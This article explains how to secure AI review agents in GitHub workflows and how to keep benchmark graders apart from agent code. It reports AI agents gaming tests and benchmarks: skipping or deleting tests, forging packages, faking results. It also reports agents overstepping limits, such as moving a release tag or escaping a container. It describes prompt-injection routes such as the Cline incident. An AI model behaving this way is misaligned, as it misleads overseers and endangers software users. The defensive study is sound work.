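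GitHub addresses this by limiting how far the server trusts the workspace. The server first checks a repository list that the compiler produced before the agent started. If it has to search the workspace, it uses a read-only Git command that doesn't run programs from the repository. Before it pushes anything, it checks the destination against the maintainers' allowlist. The agent still controls the contents of the change, so someone has to review the change like any other.

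A contributor could push a new version while the agent is still reading the old one, and the finished review might appear to cover both. The processor therefore attaches the agent's formal review to the commit that the agent saw.

### A threat detector that can also be fooled

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the job that runs between the agent and the processor. By default, the job uses the same AI engine as the main workflow. The detector reads the requests, any code changes and the workflow's instructions, which help it distinguish normal behavior from an attack. It reports true or false for each of three threats: prompt injection, a leaked secret and a malicious code change. A single "true" blocks all the requests, and so does a detector crash.

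An attacker may have influenced the text the detector reads, so the detector can be fooled too. If the same model does both jobs, the same wording is more likely to fool it both times. But the detector can't add or alter requests, or exempt them from the processor's checks. If it misses an attack, the requests still get every check they would get without a detector.

False alarms are also a problem because they stop the review from appearing. A contributor might cause one deliberately. An honest reviewer could cause one by accident, since a good review of a hostile pull request may quote the planted instruction or point out the leaked key.

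GitHub's newer specification includes a warning mode that blocks less. If the detector reports a threat in this mode, what happens depends on the type of request:

| Request | What happens after a warning |
|---|---|
| Comment, new issue or formal review | The processor adds a prominent caution |
| New commits on a pull request | The processor opens a separate pull request with a caution |
| Label change, closing an issue or merging | The processor refuses |

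If the detector crashes in warning mode, the processor adds an error notice to comments and similar requests and lets them through. The rules vary by type of request but not by threat. Under these rules, a comment that the detector flags for leaking a key in warning mode would apparently still appear, with a caution above the key. Maintainers who worry about leaks should keep the detector in blocking mode.

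Maintainers can add conventional scanners or replace the AI detector with them, but this requires care. In April 2026, an example in GitHub's documentation ran Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text "safe" or "unsafe", and then checked whether the answer contained "safe". Because "unsafe" also contains "safe", the example accepted both answers. A project that copied it would have a scanner that runs normally but never reports a threat.

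### False comments that pass every check

The date-parsing reviewer might write, "I checked the new function against leap years and found no problems." If it never did, the comment is false, but it has the right fields, contains no links or secrets, and appears on the right pull request. Catching the false claim would require examining the date function itself, which was the reviewer's job. The approval that Isbarov and colleagues obtained for a flawed security module would have passed the same checks. A later section covers how often such manipulation works.

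GitHub acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content while staying within its limits. It recommends monitoring, checks for unusual behavior and periodic review. By default, each comment ends with a note that AI generated it and a link to the run. GitHub says the system also logs network traffic, model calls and tool calls, so a suspicious maintainer can see which outside material the agent fetched. But these records help only after someone doubts the comment, and a maintainer who sees "no problems" on a routine change has little reason to check them.

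### Agentic Workflow Injection

Many projects connect a model to their workflows without anything like safe outputs. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this creates a flaw an outsider can exploit. The paper calls the problem Agentic Workflow Injection and distinguishes two patterns.

In the prompt-to-agent pattern, an outsider's text enters the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent may use them on the outsider's behalf. In the prompt-to-script pattern, the text influences a model's answer, and a later step in the workflow acts on that answer, even if the model has no tools.

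The researchers began with 1,033 actions, which are the reusable components of workflows. Most came from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's marketplace. A language model classified each action from its documentation and settings. The researchers then checked 100 of the records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They found 160 agents with tools and 572 actions that use a language model in simpler ways. The other 301 did not use a language model.

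Only 21 of the 1,033 actions had a setting that controls who may start them. The 301 actions without a model have less need of such a setting, but even excluding them, the share is under 3%.

### Tracing a stranger's text through a workflow

Wang and colleagues built a program called TaintAWI to look for flaws in real workflows. It uses taint analysis, which marks untrusted data and follows it through a program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation.

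TaintAWI draws each workflow as a graph in which arrows show where data goes and which step runs next. It marks text an outsider can write, such as an issue's title or a comment, and follows the arrows. If marked text reaches an agent's prompt, TaintAWI records a possible prompt-to-agent flaw. If marked text reaches any model's prompt, TaintAWI also marks the model's whole output, because there is no reliable way to tell which parts the outsider influenced. It records a possible prompt-to-script flaw if that output reaches an operation such as a shell command or an edit to an issue. It then discards paths that an outsider can't start, for example because the workflow runs only for maintainers.

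The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It reported 519 flaws. After manual review, they judged 496 of these exploitable (95.6% precision), or about 3.7% of the workflows. They had not seen earlier reports of 343 of these. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, but the projects had not fixed them.

The study gives less information about what TaintAWI misses. The researchers sampled 400 alerts that other tools raised but TaintAWI did not, and found 13 real flaws among them. The unsampled alerts probably contain dozens more.

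The researchers also compared TaintAWI with four existing tools, each of which found between 66 and 78 of the 496 flaws. The comparison favors TaintAWI because the 496 are its own confirmed findings and none of the other tools had a rule for following text through a model's answer. Without that rule, TaintAWI found only 103. Much of its advantage therefore comes from treating the model's answer as untrusted, which other scanners could also do.

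Of the 496 flaws, 419 followed the prompt-to-script pattern and 103 the prompt-to-agent pattern, including 26 that followed both. The possible harm varies a lot. In 307 cases the path led to a shell command or another tool, which could be serious. In 391 it led to a change on GitHub, some as minor as a wrong label.

Most of the flaws involved the simplest type of action. GitHub's `ai-inference`, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, accounted for 393 of the 496. The study counted 795 workflows that use it, so about half had a flaw. Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which gives its model far more power, appeared in 5,212 workflows but only 13 of the flaws. One likely reason is that Anthropic's action can check who is asking, and `ai-inference` can't. Another is that a model without tools needs a script to act on its answer, and the maintainers write that script themselves.

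### When the second stage trusts the first

Dividing a workflow into stages doesn't help if the later stage treats the model's answer as trustworthy. Wang and colleagues describe two official examples that had this problem.

GitHub offered a template for summarizing new issues. A model without tools read the issue and wrote a summary, and a later step posted it as a comment. That step pasted the summary into a shell command before the shell parsed it, so the shell could run part of the summary as code. Someone who opened an issue could therefore influence the command through the summary, and the command ran with a token that could write to issues.

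In late February 2026, GitHub changed the template to pass the summary as a variable, which the shell treats as a value. Copies of the old template accounted for 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports.

Google's example labeled a project's issues. One job asked Gemini for a list of issue numbers and the labels to apply, and a second job applied the labels. The second job checked the labels but not the issue numbers, so an instruction planted in one issue could cause the second job to relabel a different issue or pull request. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a close variant. Google updated the example after the researchers reported the flaw.

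GitHub's safe outputs avoid both mistakes. The processor passes a comment to GitHub as the contents of a field, so a shell never interprets it. By default, it also takes the issue number from the event that started the workflow, which would have prevented Google's problem. Maintainers who write their own second stage can do the same, and can accept labels only from a fixed list. A summary is harder to restrict because it can contain almost any text, so the script should post it without interpreting it.

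Wang and colleagues also suggest giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the outsider's text out of the maintainers' instructions, but the model still reads it, so the later stage has to check the model's answer just as strictly.

Getting the flaws fixed was slow. The researchers prioritized 187 of the 343 new flaws, in projects that seemed to be in use. They found no private way to report 102 of these, so they withheld the details and asked the maintainers to set one up. They reported the other 85 and had received 26 responses when they published. In 24 of those cases, the maintainers had accepted or fixed the flaw.

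## Who may merge and release

A project can let its AI reviewer comment on a change, approve or merge it, and publish it in a release that users install. One automation account can hold all of these permissions, and each one increases the damage an attacker can do by misleading the reviewer.

| Permission | What a misled reviewer of the date-parsing library could do | How far the maintainers can undo it |
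|---|---|---|
| Comment | Report "no problems found" on a malicious change | They can disagree and refuse to merge |
| Approve or merge | Put the change in the base branch, where later reviews get their trusted settings | They can revert it, but other jobs may already have run it |
| Publish | Send the change to everyone who installs or updates the library | They can withdraw the release, but not from machines that already have it |

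A reviewer only needs permission to comment. (A later section covers tests of reviewers restricted in this way.)

### Protecting the base branch

GitHub enforces a project's rules about who can change a protected branch and how. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a project can require a set number of approvals from people with write permission before anyone merges a pull request. GitHub counts the approvals itself, so an attacker can't satisfy the rule with a comment that calls the change safe.

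The basic rule still lets a contributor get approval for a harmless version of the date function and then push a different one. To prevent this, maintainers can have GitHub cancel an approval whenever the diff changes. They can instead require approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who pushed it, but GitHub considers canceling safer if the concern is that someone will add unapproved code.

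Administrators are exempt from the rules by default, so an agent that runs with an administrator's personal access token may be exempt too. If any automation uses an administrator's account, maintainers should apply the rules to administrators as well. If a reviewer blocks a merge and is then unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection unless the project limits who may do this.

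A project can also require status checks, such as a passing test run. Any person or program with write permission can report a status, so the project should specify which app's result it accepts. A skipped check counts as a pass. This matters because coding agents sometimes get a failing change through by deleting or skipping tests, according to a GitHub guide that @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026) summarizes.

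Some files should have a stricter approval rule. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a way to require approvals from a named team for particular files. The date-parsing project could require two maintainers to approve any change to its workflows, dependency list, agent configuration files or release script. An older option, a code owners file, assigns parts of the repository to people or teams. Charlie Labs, which sells an AI coding agent, notes that if several owners match a file, approval from any one is enough.

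### When a bot's approval counts

The answer on GitHub depends on who is approving and on the project's settings.

| Who approves | Does it count toward the required number? |
|---|---|
| Copilot, by default | No, because it leaves only a comment |
| Copilot, if an administrator allows approvals | Yes, until someone pushes new commits |
| A workflow using its job token | Only if the project's or organization's settings allow it |
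| The person who asked Copilot to write the pull request | No, someone else has to approve |

In January 2022, GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop people from using a workflow to approve their own changes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) policy *actions_can_approve_pull_requests* rates allowing such approvals as a high-severity problem. Older repositories may still allow them, so maintainers should check their own setting.

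GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the feature as a public preview on September 1. Administrators can limit approvals to certain file paths. Even with approvals off, every Copilot review now gives maintainers Copilot's assessment of whether the change is ready to approve.

Turning on Copilot approvals is risky for a public project because a contributor's pull request can supply Copilot's instructions. Limiting these approvals to low-risk paths, such as documentation, and excluding agent configuration files should reduce this risk.

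Copilot also misses bugs when nobody is trying to fool it. In GitHub's own tests on 219 proposed changes, two models reviewing together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, and the best single-model setup caught 61.3%, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Copilot's approval is therefore useful as a filter but weak grounds for merging a stranger's code.

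A project could now remove people from most of the process. In August GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) describes a feature called Agent Merge, which can address failing checks and complete the merge if the developer allows it. GitHub's announcement of Copilot approvals mentions no exception for code that Copilot wrote. Maintainers who want a person involved should therefore require approval from a named human team. On other code hosts, they can test whether a bot's approval is enough to allow a merge by having the bot approve a trial pull request.

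### Keeping reviews from starting a release

The release workflow should start only when a maintainer requests it, for example by pushing a version tag or running the workflow by hand. Pull requests, issues, comments and finished review jobs should never trigger it. The reviewer's token shouldn't be able to create tags or start other workflows. In the log-repair test by Isbarov and colleagues, Claude moved a release tag to an unreviewed commit, which could start a release in a project that publishes from tags.

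The maintainers can also put the release job in a protected environment, which is a named set of rules and secrets in GitHub Actions. When the job starts, GitHub pauses it until a named approver agrees, and the job can't read the environment's secrets before then. Originally, an approver could approve a release they had started. GitHub later added an option that requires a different person to approve (*Actions*, 2023). A project with one maintainer can't use this option, but the pause still lets that maintainer stop a release they didn't start.

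### Trusted publishing, step by step

A package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, has traditionally accepted uploads from anyone with a valid token. Projects stored that token as a secret, often for months or years. Trusted publishing replaces it with a check of the workflow's identity. For the date-parsing library on PyPI, it works like this:

1. A maintainer registers the release workflow with PyPI once, giving the repository, the workflow's file name and, optionally, the protected environment.
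2. The release job asks GitHub for an OIDC token, which names the job's repository, workflow and environment.
3. The job sends this token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the registered ones.
4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token for the library that expires after 15 minutes.
5. The job uploads the package.

PyPI would refuse an OIDC token from a hijacked review job because the token would name the wrong workflow. The project also has no permanent upload token for an attacker to find.

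Trusted publishing doesn't protect against hostile code inside the registered workflow, because that code can request an upload token too. PyPI checks the workflow's file name but not its contents, so someone with write permission could edit the workflow on another branch and run it there. A project can prevent this by registering a protected environment and allowing only the base branch or release tags to use it.

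Old upload tokens keep working until someone revokes them. An Endor Labs researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) therefore advises maintainers who adopt trusted publishing to disable publishing with traditional tokens.

### What build provenance proves

Build provenance is a signed record of which source commit and workflow run produced a package. It includes the package's hash, so anyone can check that their copy is the file the workflow built. If a project's releases normally come with provenance and a new release lacks it, someone may have uploaded that release outside the workflow.

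Valid provenance identifies the commit and workflow run that produced a release, but it doesn't show that the code is safe. If a maintainer merges a malicious change to the date function, the release will have accurate provenance that points to the malicious commit. The provenance will also be accurate if the workflow restores altered files from a cache, because it doesn't show whether everything the run used was clean. Provenance helps investigators find the source of a bad release and helps users reject one that didn't come from the project's workflow.

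### The unauthorized Cline release

The coding agent Cline comes as an editor extension, with more than five million installs, and as a command-line program (CLI) on npm. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the CLI. According to *Post-mortem*, the company's account (Rizwan, 2026), this version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate open-source program, during installation. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

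On December 21, 2025, Cline added a workflow that used Claude to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The job token could only read the repository and write to issues, so the workflow appeared to have little access to anything valuable.

In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan showed how an issue's title could lead Claude to run an attacker's code. That code could then poison the cache that Claude's workflow shared with the nightly release workflow, which let it run there with access to the publishing tokens.

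Anyone who stole Cline's nightly release tokens could upload a production release directly, without going through the workflow that required human approval. Keeping the cache out of the production workflow didn't prevent this, because the nightly tokens could also publish production releases. Cline published its nightly and production CLI releases as the same npm package, and the extension's two marketplaces tied tokens to the publisher, which was the same for both kinds of release.

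Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and tried several times to reach the company. Cline responded only after he published his findings on February 9. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. The team deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active, and then checked a management page that showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. On February 10, someone anonymously told Khan that they had Cline's npm credentials and that these still worked. He told Cline, which said the next day that it had revoked everything.

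Exactly how the attacker got the token is uncertain. Adnan Khan found signs of cache poisoning in nightly runs between January 31 and February 3. He considers the issue workflow the most obvious entry point but couldn't confirm it. The post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done but doesn't show that this attacker did it.

If the attack did follow this route, several boundaries could have interrupted it:

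- **No shell for the issue workflow.** Claude could have sorted issues with a few read-only tools and a restricted way to apply labels. A planted instruction might still have produced a wrong label, but not a poisoned cache.
- **No shared cache in release workflows.** The attacker's code could have run in the issue workflow without reaching the publishing tokens.
- **A separate package for nightly releases.** A stolen nightly token could have published only nightly versions, which fewer people install.
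- **Trusted publishing, with old tokens revoked.** A temporary upload token stolen around February 1 would have expired long before February 17. The attacker could still have published a package while their code was running in the nightly workflow.

The most important flaw was the missing boundary between the issue workflow and the release workflow, which made every new issue a possible route to the release credentials. Cline has since removed the AI workflow, stopped using caches wherever publishing credentials are present, and moved npm publishing entirely to OIDC with provenance. It now also tests revoked credentials directly. To check for other unauthorized releases, the team had to download the npm packages from the original exposure window and compare them with the source code file by file. Provenance should make such audits easier.

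### How much attention an approval gets

Human approval is an authorization boundary because a model can't approve a change as a maintainer without the maintainer's credentials. A misled model can still write a convincing comment, so the protection also depends on whether the maintainer examines the change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers with enough activity to analyze, the average rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

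The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

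Because the total number of pull requests also grew, these percentages understate the change. They imply that about nine times as many pull requests got no human review, and about four times as many got no written comment from a human reviewer. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures don't show how many approved code they hadn't read.

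The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses incidents and hidden defects. It is also a weak measure of security, since one malicious change among thousands would barely affect the rate. The company was an enthusiastic adopter with unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may see smaller effects.

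Evidence on how open-source projects review AI-assisted pull requests is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI research repositories, another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with AI use, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas a cautious project would want them to get more scrutiny and slower approval.

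He et al. recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and monitoring which code people no longer examine. The date-parsing project could approve a typo fix quickly and reserve careful reading for outside code and any change to its workflows or dependencies.

Release approvals take less attention than merge approvals because releases are less frequent. If the library merges 40 pull requests a month and publishes once, a maintainer only has to confirm one release as intentional. The approval would stop a release that nobody planned, as long as every upload has to go through the protected workflow. It wouldn't reliably catch a malicious change among the 40, because few approvers will reread a month of code before publishing.

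## Keeping a benchmark's grader separate from the code it grades

A maintainer can overrule an AI reviewer that wrongly reports no problems, but people rarely check benchmark scores this way, even though companies use them to decide which model to deploy. The agent being tested also starts with more control than a contributor has, because it gets a machine with a shell before anyone grades its work. In many benchmarks, the tests then run on that same machine.

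### From a task to a score

A benchmark could turn an old bug in the date-parsing library into a task. Suppose the function once rejected February 29 and a maintainer later fixed it. Scoring an agent on this task would usually go as follows:

1. The benchmark's operators build a container image with the library as it was just before the fix, and give the agent a description of the bug.
2. The agent edits files in the container, runs commands and installs packages.
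3. The harness, which is the program that runs the benchmark, saves the agent's changes as a patch.
4. The harness adds the hidden tests and runs them. Some of them failed before the real fix and should now pass, and others check that existing features still work.
5. A parser reads the test log and picks out the result of each test.
6. The grader records a pass if every listed test passed. The benchmark's score is the share of tasks passed.

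If all of this happens in one container, code that the agent controls can influence every part of it.

| Part | What the agent's code can alter | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Programs and package caches that the tests use | Run the tests in a fresh container |
| Patch | Settings files that the test program loads automatically | Accept changes only in declared places |
| Hidden tests | Test files and the sample data they read | Restore trusted copies |
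| Test run | The recorded results, because the submitted function runs inside the test program | Decide the result in a separate process |
| Parser | Log lines that look like passes | Accept only fixed fields within size limits |
| Score | The file that holds the result | Store it where the agent can't write |

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 real projects. Its original harness ran the tests in the same container that the agent had just used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scripted agent could pass without editing any source code, just by replacing the Python interpreter with a program that always reports success.

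Sharing the container also causes problems for agents that aren't trying to cheat. In 44 runs, the harness failed to apply the hidden tests because the agent had edited sample data that those tests also change. Compiled files left over from an agent's work could also make the harness test the old code.

### High scores with nothing solved

In April 2026, a team at UC Berkeley led by Hao Wang published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks. The team's exploit agent solved no tasks but scored 100%, or very close to it, on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

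The following month, the team described BenchJack, a tool that automates these audits, in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026). BenchJack directs a coding agent (Claude Code in their experiments) to map how a benchmark grades and where agent-controlled data reaches the grader. The coding agent then checks the benchmark for eight classes of flaw that the team drew from earlier incidents, builds an exploit, and keeps improving it to raise the score. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

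BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed collection, where its exploit passed every task in a database subset but scored below 90% overall.

| Benchmark | Main flaw | Missing boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld | The grader trusts output that the agent can alter | Between running the work and judging it |
| SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE | The same, and the agent and grader share an environment | Between running and judging, and between the agent's machine and the grader's |
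| Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench | The agent and grader share an environment | Between the agent's machine and the grader's |
| NetArena, AgentBench | The grader executes the agent's answer as code | Between the answer as data and the grader's own program |
| WebArena | The agent can reach the answers, and text matching is loose | Between the agent and the answers |
| MLE-bench | The agent can reach the answers, and the scoring logic has gaps | Between the agent and the answers |

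Loose matching and gaps in scoring logic are weak tests, so no boundary would fix them.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Most affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can be enough for a near-perfect score. These scores show what each grader would accept from an attacker who has studied it, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary models cheat. Wang and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which two older models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried to game the score in more than 30% of runs.

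Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark, and ran BenchJack again to measure the share of tasks it could still cheat on. One round of repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, and the share fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the share was zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10% on the other two.

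SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after the first round of repairs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent and grader sharing an environment, a design flaw that patching the scoring code can't fix. That can't be the whole explanation, because they list the same flaw for SWE-bench Pro, where the repairs worked.

### Grading a copy of the work

Dan and colleagues rebuilt SWE-Bench Pro to grade in a clean container. The new harness saves the agent's patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the task's image and runs the tests there, so replaced programs and altered caches don't carry over into grading. While the agent works, its container can connect only to the model.

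Blocking network access led some agents to forge what they could no longer download. Gemini 3.8 Flash faked records of a dependency or altered the package cache in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, forged a package version. All of these attempts passed in the agent's container and failed in the clean one. Testing in a clean container doesn't detect forgeries inside the patch, such as an imitation of a missing library, so Dan and colleagues check patches for those separately.

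Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, apply the same idea to work that ends in a running system. In each of their 136 tasks, an agent writes or repairs the configuration that gets an application running in Docker or Kubernetes. They call their method replay grading. When the agent submits, the harness:

1. collects only the files that the task declares, such as container build files and monitoring settings;
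2. destroys the live environment;
3. lays the collected files over untouched copies of the task's other files and redeploys the system in a fresh sandbox;
4. runs the hidden checks.

In their notation, the score is

s(w′) = Φ(C, Deploy_E(Π_g(w′), F))

Here w′ is the workspace the agent leaves, and Π_g(w′) is the declared files in it. F is the untouched files, and Deploy_E starts the system in environment E. Φ runs the checks C and returns the score. The workspace enters the formula only through Π_g, so no other files in it can affect the score.

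This rule can also reject honest work. An agent might start a missing service by hand or add a password directly to the running cluster, and both changes are lost with the live environment. The harness also discards any bug fix to the application's source code and uses the original. Each task's instructions say that the grader will redeploy the submission from scratch, so these rejections seem fair for a test of reproducible deployment, though they wouldn't be for a test of emergency repairs to a live system. Similarly, a date-parsing benchmark that collected only `.py` files would fail a correct solution that kept its time-zone table in a separate data file.

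The checks cover whether the system builds, becomes ready, behaves correctly and meets the specification, and a task counts as solved only if the system passes all four. Ding and colleagues tried submitting the unchanged workspace, a mechanical transcription of the specification, and a generic placeholder server. None of these solved any task, but their average partial scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.44 out of 1, so a partial score in that range is weak evidence of skill. The best of the seven models tested solved 75% of the tasks.

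Network restrictions are looser during grading than before it. Ding and colleagues sent the agent's traffic through a logged proxy but gave builds unrestricted internet access during grading, so a submitted build file could have contacted any address. The revised SWE-Bench Pro also reopens the network for grading, because 32 tasks need downloads.

### Separating the tests from the verdict

A test has to run the submitted date function, and if the function runs inside the test program, it can change the program's record of what passed, even in a clean container. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment that moved the tests to a separate container with a clean image. Among attackers that could read the grading code, the strongest still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks. They propose also separating running the tests from judging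 the results, and built a framework called SplitBench to do it.

SplitBench's threat model assumes that the attacker knows the task, the grading code and how SplitBench works. Only the hidden data (expected answers and unreleased test inputs) and a random seed for each run stay secret. The attacker's code may also take over the whole environment that runs it.

SplitBench's threat model assumes that the benchmark's authors, the isolation technology and SplitBench's own components can be trusted. It still covers attacks on those components, such as output that makes the grader run out of memory. It excludes kernel flaws, hardware side channels, misuse of a permitted website, weak tests and answers that are already public.

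Their main example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The agent has to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, returns `"ace"`. SplitBench handles the task as follows:

1. The agent works in its own container, which SplitBench then stops.
2. A capture container with no network access finds the files the agent changed in the permitted directories. It leaves out test files and compiled files, and SplitBench checks the resulting list.
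3. SplitBench copies the changes onto a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the language there.
4. A trusted program called the Oracle sends the expression to a test container, without the expected answer.
5. A small program called the adapter runs the expression and returns the result.
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the right form and size.
7. The Oracle compares the reply with `"ace"` and decides whether the test passed.

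In the original benchmark, one test file contains both the expression and the answer, and it runs alongside the agent's code. In SplitBench, the Oracle compares values, so a forged report that the test passed has no effect. Even if the agent's code takes over the adapter, it still has to return `"ace"` for an expression it first sees during grading.

SplitBench gives each test, or each group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, its own copy of the environment. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent writes a program that must work in both Python and C. Both ran in one environment, so the Python part could replace the compiled C program with one that printed the expected answer. SplitBench prevents this by running them in separate copies.

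| From | To | What crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's container | Grading | Changed files in permitted directories, within limits on number and size |
| Oracle | Test container | Test inputs without the answers |
| Test container | Oracle | One data record in a fixed format, and any output files the task declares |
| Agent's container | The internet | Model requests through a relay, and traffic to permitted sites through a proxy |
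| Grading | Agent's container | Nothing |

Like the credential proxies described earlier, the relay keeps the model key from the agent. By default it also blocks web search and file storage on the model provider's servers, which the agent could otherwise use to look up answers or leave notes for a later run.

### The cost and the effect on honest scores

Using SplitBench with an existing benchmark requires rewriting the benchmark's grading. Houlamy and colleagues gave this work to AI agents, which converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. Most of the tasks the agents couldn't convert need a running service or special privileges, or set a speed target.

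The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public model prices. The total for all 180 was about $3,000, not counting coordination and later revisions. A second agent reviewed each conversion and found problems in 173, including security problems in 67, so skipping the review to save money would carry considerable risk.

To measure the effect on honest work, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt every task, then graded the same files with both the original grader and SplitBench. The graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. The 18 disagreements had these causes:

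- In 5, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes.
- In 12, the agent had changed or added test files. SplitBench ignored these and used the original tests.
- In 1, the submission behaved differently from run to run.

The 98.7% leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because the files contained symbolic links. Houlamy and colleagues call this an error in two of the conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the figure to about 98.2%.

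Agents also solved about as many tasks when they worked under SplitBench from the start. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in two runs with the original setup, and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. GPT passed 142 both times with the original setup, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench. SplitBench turns off web search and discards software that the agent installs outside the task's files, which could account for some of the lost passes.

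### Attacks on SplitBench

During the conversions, AI agents wrote 429 attacks tailored to the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. However, Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected the attacks written for it, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks.

In a later campaign, which is a better test, Claude Opus 5.5 made 360 attempts to get a pass without solving the task. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of them.

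| Completed attempts | Attacker knew the design | Attacker also had the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

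Weak tests in the original benchmarks explain most of the passes. For example, one Terminal-Bench task is to count the tokens in a dataset, but its test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. The attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million.

The faked implementations show that the Oracle, which judges results by their values, can't check how the code produced them. One task asked the agent to make a library reject header values that contain line breaks. The attacker left the library unfixed and took over the adapter, which then reported the rejections the Oracle expected.

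SplitBench also makes an exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. A DeepSWE task may have thousands of them. For 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the test program's own report on these tests. The Oracle still checks the new feature by value, but a submission that adds the feature and breaks something else could forge the regression results and pass.

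### If the container fails

The attacker in this campaign had instructions not to try to escape its container or attack the relay, the proxy or the host, because without them the model's safeguards stopped it. Houlamy and colleagues checked the container configuration, relay and proxy by reviewing the code. The campaign therefore did not test how well the containers withstand attack.

SplitBench runs on Docker, so a kernel exploit would defeat all of its boundaries. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the machine. Houlamy and colleagues assume that new defensive programs will get such flaws patched, but a patch protects only machines where it is installed. SplitBench's design would also work with microVMs, which seem a better choice for testing models with strong hacking skills.

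Even when a container is secure, damage can also come through the files and services that the host shares with it. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a container system for evaluating small coding agents and the attacks on its seven versions. The first version passed all 52 of its own escape tests but still had four serious security holes.

The nine serious attacks used things the host shared with the container, and none of the attacks broke out of the container. In one, the host ran an installation script that an agent had edited. Others relied on the host following a planted link while copying files, or on its model server being able to fetch addresses named in a request. AI agents both built and reviewed the system. The final version passed 200 tests, and the reviewers found nothing of high or medium severity.

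SplitBench's capture step addresses part of this problem. It runs nothing from the agent's workspace, and SplitBench treats the capture container as possibly compromised. A benchmark operator can check any harness for this problem by listing each step in which the host opens, copies or installs something the agent wrote.

### Answers in the repository and on the web

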